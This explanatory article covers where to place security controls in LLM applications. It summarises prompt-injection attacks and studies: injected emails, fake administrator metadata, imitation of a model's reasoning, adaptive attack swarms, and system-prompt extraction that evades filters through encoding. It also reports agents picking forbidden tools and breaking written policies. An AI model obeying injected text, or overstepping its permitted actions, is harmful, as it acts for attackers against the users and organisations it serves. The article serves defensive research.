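# Where to place security controls in LLM applications, and how far a compromise can reach

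## What is an LLM application made of, and where can a security control sit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the sequence. An LLM application is software that builds the model's input, called the prompt, and acts on the model's output. Chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort mail can all be LLM applications. Securing them differs from securing ordinary software mainly because the model processes the developer's instructions and a stranger's text in the same way.

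A control is a mechanism meant to prevent, limit or detect a harmful action. Developers can put one in the model, in the application's code, in the components that retrieve documents, or at a gateway that requests pass through. What a control can do in each place depends on the path a request takes.

### One request, step by step

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes an LLM application's setting in four parts: the user, the application, the model and an external resource such as a web page. A company's system usually has a few more. For example, an assistant might be able to read an employee's mail, search the company's internal documents and send messages. An employee in purchasing asks it to find what a supplier wrote about a late delivery, check whether the contract allows a penalty, and send a summary to a manager.

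1. The employee types the request into a chat window. The application knows who has signed in, so the request arrives with an identity attached.
2. The request crosses a gateway. A gateway is a proxy between an application and its models or tools, through which requests and responses pass. This company also routes incoming requests through it, so one question will cross it several times in different forms.
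3. The application code assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's words and descriptions of the available tools. The program that does this, and that later carries out the tool calls the model proposes, is the harness.
4. A retrieval component searches the internal documents and returns the best-matching passages, here some clauses of the supply contract. The harness pastes them into the prompt.
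5. The model produces text. This may be an answer, or it may be a tool call: the name of a tool with arguments, such as a mail search for the supplier's name.
6. The harness runs the tool call, adds the mail it finds to the prompt and calls the model again. After a few rounds the model proposes a call that sends the summary to the manager, and the harness carries that out too.
7. The model writes a closing reply, which the application shows to the employee.

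This assistant is an agent because its model chooses actions over several steps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop with a similar task, in which an agent searches recent mail for an event, summarises what happened and saves the summary to a file. The model only writes text that names a tool, and ordinary code performs the action. Most controls outside the model rely on this separation between proposing an action and performing it.

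Many LLM applications call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling external tools and data sources. The AI company Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server offers tools, data and prompt templates. The host (the assistant in the example) runs clients that send requests to these servers.

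The protocol has been stateless since its July 2026 version, which means that every request is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). In the sample request from the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the tool name "search" is in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message, and the query "otters" is in the body. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore identify a call to a tool that sends messages, for example, but not the recipient.

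### Instructions and data in one sequence

When the model runs in step 5, the prompt holds text from at least four sources: the developer, the employee, whoever wrote the contract and whoever wrote the tool descriptions. After step 6 it also holds the supplier's mail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives all of this as one stream of tokens. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The tag around a tool's output is supposed to mean that the model should use the text but never obey it. But the tags are tokens like the rest, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a passage comes from by how it is written more than by its tag.

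Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the text sits in content that the model reads on behalf of someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) gave the original account of the indirect kind, and showed that an attacker with no access to an application could steer it by planting text where the application was likely to retrieve it. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to assess a job candidate whose CV contains a line telling the model to name this candidate the best fit. In the company assistant, the supplier's email could contain a paragraph asking the assistant to forward the contract to an outside address. The employee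 didn't ask for this and may never see the paragraph.

People often use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, from prompt injection, which means getting it to treat an attacker's content as instructions. Forwarding a contract is a normal task for an office assistant and breaks no general safety policy, but it is harmful here because the request came from an attacker.

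SQL injection also involves mixing data with instructions, because text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately so that the database can never interpret it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is misleading because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in separation between instructions and data for a programmer to enforce. Training and labelling make models obey injected text less often, but they don't create that separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

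Another difficulty, which the SQL comparison leaves out, is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. It finds that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. Tool descriptions are also outside text, and they are useless unless the model follows them. These instructions differ from an attack in where they came from and how much they change the task, but a bare sequence of tokens records neither well.

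*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) attributes the problem to the protocol, which carries data and control in a single natural-language channel. This seems to assign somewhat too much of the blame to MCP. The 2023 description of a prompt as instructions joined to data does not involve MCP, and a tool connected in any other way would still deliver its output into the same prompt. MCP does make it easy to connect many more sources of such text.

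### What an attacker gains

An injected instruction once led at worst to a bad answer, but when the model has tools, it can start a chain of real actions, as the security researcher Ariel Fogel described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). A component, such as a model, tool, document store or gateway, is compromised when an attacker steers it. The reach of the compromise, which practitioners call the blast radius, is everything the attacker can read, change or send from that component.

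To estimate how far a compromise can reach when a model calls tools, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. In the company assistant, the attacker would have one employee's mailbox, every document the assistant can search, and the power to write to people in the employee's name. The range of documents depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it searches with the employee's own permissions, the attacker gets what someone in purchasing may read. If it searches through a service account that can open everything, a paragraph injected through an email could give the attacker access to the whole document store. The model and the injected text are the same in both cases, which is why so much work on defence goes into permissions and into isolation, the separation of components by defined and checked channels.

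### Three older ideas

Security engineers worked out most of the vocabulary for this in the 1970s and 1980s, for computers that many people shared.

The principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This "limits the damage" from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. For example, the assistant doesn't need permission to send mail while it is only answering a question about the contract.

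This is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but each request sets an agent's purpose. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a comment on a specific numbered issue saying that the work is done. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box, but nobody could have specified that permission before the user asked. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the prompt may already contain untrusted text that could influence whatever works out the new ones.

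The reference monitor comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and the threat that worried Anderson's panel was a malicious user with a legitimate account. Their answer was a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user may do. It must meet three requirements:

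- nobody can tamper with it
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel applied these requirements to a contemporary machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. If the operating system itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse as the third requirement demands. A language model that checks its own tool calls fails that requirement by a much wider margin.

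Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the "always invoked" requirement into the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They added that this needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. In the assistant, the model makes every tool call, regardless of whose words prompted it.

That is the confused deputy problem, which Hardy (1988) illustrates with a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy*. A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler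 had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy finds that each piece of code did what its author intended. The records were overwritten because the compiler held authority from both its owner and its user, and had no way to specify which it was using.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would write the statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one supplied by the user. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and Krakauer and Schaad likewise see no equivalent fix for a deputy whose responses can vary and whose reasoning nobody can inspect. They seem right about the model, but the harness is ordinary code and can run the document search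 with the employee's permissions instead of its own. This limits what a confused model can reach.

### Four places and three measures

Other authors classify the places for a control differently. Christodorescu and colleagues group defences into model, system and user levels. Krakauer and Schaad, who write for people building MCP servers, use server, gateway and protocol. For a team that runs a whole application, the practical choice is between the model, the application code, the retrieval components and the gateway. Three measures help to compare these options.

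Coverage is the set of actions that pass the point where a control can check them. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement calls for full coverage, but a control may cover only some actions. A permission check in the retrieval component covers every document search but no outgoing messages. It also doesn't protect a secret that a developer has pasted into the system prompt, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out. A gateway covers the tool calls that go through it, but if the harness connects directly to the mail server to send mail, the gateway can't check those messages, however good its rules are.

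A deterministic control applies a stated rule, so the same input always gets the same decision. A learned control uses a trained model to decide, and testing is the only way to estimate its error rate.

Evidence is the set of records a control leaves that let someone else establish what was asked, decided and done. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a related idea, compromise recording, and compare it to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief will get in, but the owner will find the damage. They had doubts about using it in computers, where a clever intruder can undo the traces. For the same reason, a log that the compromised component can rewrite is weak evidence.

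It is easy to run place and determinism together, and to think of the gateway as the home of firm rules and of everything near the model as guesswork. Krakauer and Schaad treat where to counter a threat and how far to trust a control placed there as "two distinct questions", and the company assistant bears them out. Both kinds of control are available almost everywhere:

| Place | A stated rule | A trained model's judgement |
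|---|---|---|
| Model | Hardly possible in the model itself, though the program that runs it can force its output into a fixed format | Training to rank the system prompt above retrieved text |
| Application code | Refuse any message to an address outside the company | A second model scores each draft message for confidential content |
| Retrieval | Return only documents that this employee may open | A classifier drops passages that look like instructions |
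| Gateway | Reject calls to any tool not on a list | A classifier scores each request for signs of injection |

So the news that a company "has a gateway" says little about whether its controls are predictable.

### Repeatable is not the same as stated

A classifier with fixed weights and no random sampling gives the same text the same score every time, so vendors can truthfully call it deterministic. This helps when someone has to reproduce an incident, but the classifier is still a learned control, and the only way to know whether it will let a text through is to run it on that text.

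Krakauer and Schaad propose asking whether a programmer can write a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, to prove that the control works. This is possible for the rule about outside addresses. The code compares the part of the address after the @ sign with a short list, so a few tests and a reading of the code establish how it treats every possible address. A programmer can also write tests for the classifier, and they will pass each time, but each test shows only how the classifier scores one text, and changing a word may change the result.

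This matters more against an attacker than average accuracy suggests. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a reference monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and observe that attackers can exploit the other 1%. If we assume, roughly, that each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better. Repeatability also helps the attacker a little, since a wording that has worked once will work every time until someone changes the classifier.

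A stated rule can still be a bad one. A filter that blocks a known attack phrase is deterministic, but David C warns against relying on it because there are infinite ways to say the same thing. In Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel reports attacks in which a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because it already included the commands the agent needed. The rule about outside addresses would stop the assistant from forwarding the contract to a stranger, but not from sending a colleague in accounts false, supposedly new bank details for the supplier.

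## How far can the model be relied on to refuse injected instructions?

A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so developers try to train one into it. They give the model many prompts in which an outsider has planted an instruction, and reward it for continuing with the user's task. The best models now ignore nearly every attack that worked on their predecessors, but an attacker with a capable model and a few hundred tries can still succeed. Published success rates vary widely depending on how testers count successes.

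### Ranking the sources of text

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an influential training target called the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of privilege levels, running from system messages at the top through developer and user messages to tool responses at the bottom. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level. In the company assistant, the supplier's email arrives as a tool response, so it has the lowest privilege. If the email contains an instruction to send the contract to an outside address, the model should treat it as information about the email and not send the contract.

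The training exercises can be simple. In IH-Challenge, a set from OpenAI, a system message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-priority message has an empty slot for an attacker to fill. A short program then checks whether the model's reply broke the rule. This makes scoring easy, but it also rewards loopholes. In one exercise, the system message banned Unicode symbols, and the automated attacker scored a win by asking for a reply in Chinese.

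Other researchers have focused on separating instructions from data. StruQ, short for structured queries, puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separately marked parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instruction. SecAlign uses preference optimisation. For a prompt containing an injection, it pairs an answer that does the user's task with one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to favour the first. Meta SecAlign applies the idea to larger models that can run as agents. All three rely on the model's learned behaviour, and no other part of the system enforces the separation.

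### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Many defences published by 2025 had reported attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, including prompting techniques, trained models and separate detectors. Against most of the twelve, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic attack programs run with little compute. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities used adaptive attacks, which change in response to how the defence behaves. Their programs generated attack texts, scored the results, revised the promising ones and repeated the process. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

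Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, to keep the model on the user's task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task, which helps to explain why repeating the task did so little to stop the model from following them.

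Training models to refuse injected instructions did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of the time with the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system message. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

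The 95% figure shows that a patient attacker can nearly always find a malicious email that works. It is not the share of such emails that would work on a real product, because these attackers had generous computing budgets and plenty of feedback. The fixed-attack figure of 1% misled anyone who used it to choose a defence, because it suggested that even a patient attacker would rarely succeed.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defences to training against a fixed collection of attacks, which teaches a model to recognise only those attacks. Researchers on image classifiers had already learned this. Meaningful robustness has come only from generating new attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then only for the kinds of attack generated. For language models, this requires an automated attacker good enough to be worth training against.

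### An attacker inside the training loop

In an email scenario, an automated attack that keeps and refines its most promising attempts succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that no model is completely immune and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, takes this much further. It is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, by self-play: attacker and defenders train at the same time, each against the other. A round goes like this:

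1. A defender starts an ordinary agent task, such as reading mail, browsing or writing code, and the training program pauses it at a tool call.
2. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original tool output, and receives a goal, for example sending simulated private data to an outside address.
3. It may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can try drafts on the defender, often read what the defender did with them, and revise.
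4. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any edit that a real attacker could not have made.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task.

Without the last step's condition about finishing the task, a defender could be perfectly secure by refusing everything, but it would be useless. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few similar tricks, so OpenAI set it against a varied group of defenders and made it look for each one's specific weaknesses. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models.

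OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most striking gain was against an attack that imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy without self-play, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues also held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, whole datasets and all of agentic coding, and trained only on the rest. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and up to 89%. The training therefore generalised to attacks it had not covered, but many still succeeded.

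TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect figure matters more for an assistant that reads strangers' mail. GPT-Red also helped train GPT-5.6, so outside tests are stronger evidence.

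### What a public contest found

The largest outside test is a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The contestant writes part of a marketing email in the same inbox and must use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's reply also had to show no sign of the attack, which is a sensible condition because most users read the reply and not the log of tool calls.

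Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

The organisers then replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. So an attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses has a better chance if they develop their attacks on the most resistant model available. One template was based on the pretence that the model was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes,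 it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Newer models mostly resist such reused attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and Wallace and colleagues found no genuine success against GPT-5.6 among the contest's 2025 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a later collection of 1,804 attacks from 2026. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Only the leading models have rates this low. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest.

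GPT-5.6 does worse on this kind of test than on OpenAI's own. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark, in which attackers got through GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The difference may be small partly because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's precursors in training since GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.5 already had some of the benefit. But the tests also rank the models differently. OpenAI's indirect tests put Sol slightly behind the smaller Terra and Luna, while Gray Swan's put it ahead of them. A model's resistance to one attacker seems to be a rather poor guide to its resistance to another.

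The benchmark also makes any model that contestants have not yet attacked directly look more robust than it is. Gray Swan trained an adaptive attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. Without the separate probes Anthropic uses to inspect tool results, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. On the contest benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker given 15 tries had succeeded against the same model 0.3% of the time.

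### Sixteen agents and 320 tries

To find out whether models that resisted nearly all the contest attacks were safe, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a new test and built a stronger attacker.

The test has 100 synthetic scenarios. In each, the user requests a task that uses one set of tools, and the attacker tries to trigger a specific call to an unrelated tool. In one example, the user books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking confirmation is meant to make the model record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack succeeds only if the model's call matches the attacker's target almost exactly, with the right tool and every number correct.

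Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals for the injected instructions, such as recording a heart rate. A model might refuse to delete a mailbox because deletion looks dangerous, even though it had accepted the attacker's text as an instruction. When the goal is harmless, the only reason to refuse is that the user didn't ask for it. They add that harmless, routine administrative tasks can combine into an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and then deletes the originals.

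The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents, in eight teams of two. Each agent gets 20 tries, which makes up to 320 per scenario. The agents post notes on a shared whiteboard and can look up the best attempts so far, and each team starts from a written strategy. The Gemini models defended themselves without safety classifiers or any other protection outside the model, and the attackers could not see the defender's reasoning. With Gemini 4 Argon running the swarm, the defenders held out in this share of scenarios:

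| Defender | Resisted after 150 tries | Resisted at full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They did very badly, but Gemini 3.6 Flash did about as badly, so open weights can't be the whole explanation.

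The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the weaker Flash models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 tries in every scenario. When Argon itself was the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios. A defender's score can therefore go out of date as stronger attacking models appear. Attackers also gain from experience. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash using a fixed list of strategies, the defender resisted in 34% of scenarios. When the swarm began with no strategies but could save each one that worked for use in later scenarios, resistance fell to 5%.

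The 66% figure is not a forecast for a real product, because harmless goals probably make the attacker's job easier and a real product usually has other defences. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside protections switched on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios with openly malicious goals, and it succeeded in only six. But that run also used a weaker attacking model and just 25 tries, so it doesn't show how much the protections contributed. For the company assistant, the harmless goals are fairly realistic, since forwarding a document is one of its normal tasks. The main gap is that the defenders included no GPT or Claude model, so the swarm's results can't rank the leading companies against each other.

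### Why a small failure rate adds up

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on the others. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

As in the previous section, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 0.1% per try, the attacker needs 1,000 tries to reach the same chance. To keep the total chance over 100 tries to 1%, the success rate would have to be about one in 10,000 per try. If testers see no successes in *N* independent tries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*N*, so confirming a rate that low would take some 30,000 failed attacks in a row.

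Real tries are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction.

Treating attempts as independent overestimates the attacker's chances when some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks succeed on 2% of tries in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average is 1% per try. At that average, 100 independent tries would succeed at least once in 63% of scenarios, but the real figure is about 43%, because half the scenarios can never be broken. Published results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Shade's attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.68% of the time. If they had been independent, 200 attempts per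 scenario would have broken nearly all of the 40 coding scenarios, but they broke 27.

Treating each try as independent underestimates an attacker that learns from its results. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could read the result of each try before writing the next did better than one that made the same number of separate tries, and its lead grew with the number of tries. The swarm's results against Gemini 4 Argon hint at the same effect. After 150 tries, 87% of the scenarios had survived. At that rate, 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, would have survived all 320 tries, but 66% did. With only 100 scenarios, this could be chance, and the same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts its 10% survival rate almost exactly. Still, the surviving scenarios should have been the harder ones, so the attacks should have slowed down, but against Argon they sped up.

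Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But they can spread their attempts across many people, for example by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. Because those emails share a wording, their chances of success are closely related. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, even on the more robust models. A wording that gets past one employee's assistant will therefore probably get past many others that run on the same model, and this isn't visible in an average of 0.1% over all wordings.

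### What the model can judge, and what it can't check

A great practical advantage of resistance in the model is that it covers everything the model reads and every action it proposes. If a developer connects the company assistant to a new calendar tool, the model can refuse an instruction injected into a calendar entry without anyone having to write a new rule.

The model can also judge meaning, so it can catch some injections that rules on tool calls would miss. In one of GPT-Red's attacks, a user asks for a printable agenda for a children's sports camp, and a web page the agent reads contains a line telling parents to wire the fees to a bank account. GPT-5.1 put the line in the agenda, but GPT-5.6 recognised it as an injection and left it out. There was no suspicious tool call for a rule to block, because the harm was in one sentence of a document the user had asked for.

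But this protection varies with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. In a graphical interface, where the model works from screenshots, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Protection also varies between models, and a newer model can be easier to attack. Shade succeeded on 0.3% of its attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, and on 9.26% against the newer and more capable Fable 5.1. A company that upgrades the model behind its assistant has therefore replaced a security control and ought to test it again, even if its own code hasn't changed.

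The model also cannot verify who is asking. Ordinary software can look up which account sent a message, but the model has only what the harness puts in the prompt. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack a vending machine in its office, which is run by an AI agent that talks to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by adding fake metadata that marked its message as coming from a trusted administrator. A better-trained model might have been more likely to reject the message, but it would still have been guessing from text. The assistant has the same problem with an email that appears to come from the head of purchasing.

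Finally, testing gives only statistical assurance. Nasr and colleagues observe that it can never prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is that a determined attempt to break the defence fails. If a model resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios against a particular attacker in a particular month, that doesn't guarantee that the assistant will never forward the contract. Adding "never send documents outside the company" to the system prompt doesn't guarantee it either, because the model weighs that sentence against everything else it reads, including the supplier's email.

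## What changes when a rule moves from the prompt into application code?

If the rule "never send documents outside the company" is only in the system prompt, it works only when the model follows it. The harness can instead enforce the rule in code. When the model proposes a message, the code checks the recipient's address against a list and either sends the message or returns an error. Injected text may still cause the model to propose a prohibited message, but it can't affect the check.

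In experiments that test a similar rule in the prompt and in application code, the code version nearly always fails less often, and its failure rate is often zero. Several of those zeros follow from the design of the system or the test, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

### One rule in two places

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks for which the most suitable tool was one the agent had no permission to use. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The models chose from between 71 and 182 tools under three conditions: with no guidance, with a system prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest, and with a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. They chose a forbidden tool in this share of tasks:

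| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from how the application is built, so they would hold for any other model. A model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list, and if it produces the name anyway, a second check rejects the call. But hiding some tools doesn't prevent misuse of the others. The company assistant needs its mail tool, and an attacker can forward the contract with that tool alone.

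The figures for the written allowlist are probably too high for ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Haiku called no tool 99% of the time, whether the rule was in the prompt or in the proxy. Llama called no tool 13% of the time with the rule in the prompt and 29% with it in the proxy.

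A newer model also breaks rules written in its prompt, though including them clearly helps. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 98.5% of threat episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that restricts how an agent uses a tool it needs. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained instructions to send top-secret files to an attacker. When the prompt warned against this, the agent sent the files in all five trials. When code blocked external email that drew on both untrusted text and sensitive files, the agent never sent them and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. The test was small and used an older model,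 but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Agents also break written rules when nobody is attacking them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter open model as an airline's customer-service agent, with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the tool calls that changed a booking or other record, 66.3% broke the policy. When the policy was compiled into rules that code checked before each call, the figure fell to 2.6%. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and if one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the 66.3% drops to 36.8%.

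Blocking calls did not make this agent less useful. It completed 47.6% of the airline tasks with the rules in code and 39.2% without. That difference could be chance on single attempts, but the gain was statistically significant when the agent had to complete a task two, three or four times in a row. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar gain on the same benchmark with three leading models, from 74.7% to 81.5%. When a call is blocked, the model receives an error with a reason and can then try something permitted.

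### Filtering what the model writes

Some attacks do their harm through the model's reply, so there is no tool call to check. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a system prompt and tried to extract them. An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round, and the five that scored best became the basis for later ones. Each attack ran until one reply leaked nearly everything or 500 rounds had passed.

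Input screening failed in round 39, rules against revealing credentials in round 49, delimiters around the user's text in round 84, priority labels in round 247, and rules at both ends of the prompt in round 277. A filter in code that blocked any reply containing substrings of the system prompt never failed. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks without a leak, but they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each of the two configurations that used the filter.

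The input screening that failed first also used fixed rules in code, with a model as a second layer. Its rules had to cover every way of asking for the prompt, while the output filter only had to match one known text.

The filter's perfect record shows only that it stops verbatim leaks, which a few unit tests could also have shown. The scorer looked for much the same strings as the filter. It searched each reply for the exact secrets, the bot's name and any run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt, so the filter had already blocked nearly everything that could have counted as a leak. A secret spelled out letter by letter, or encoded in a scheme such as base64, would have passed the filter and scored zero, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also used this score to choose which prompts to develop, so it would have treated a working encoding as a failure and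 moved on. How much an attacker could extract in other forms remains unknown.

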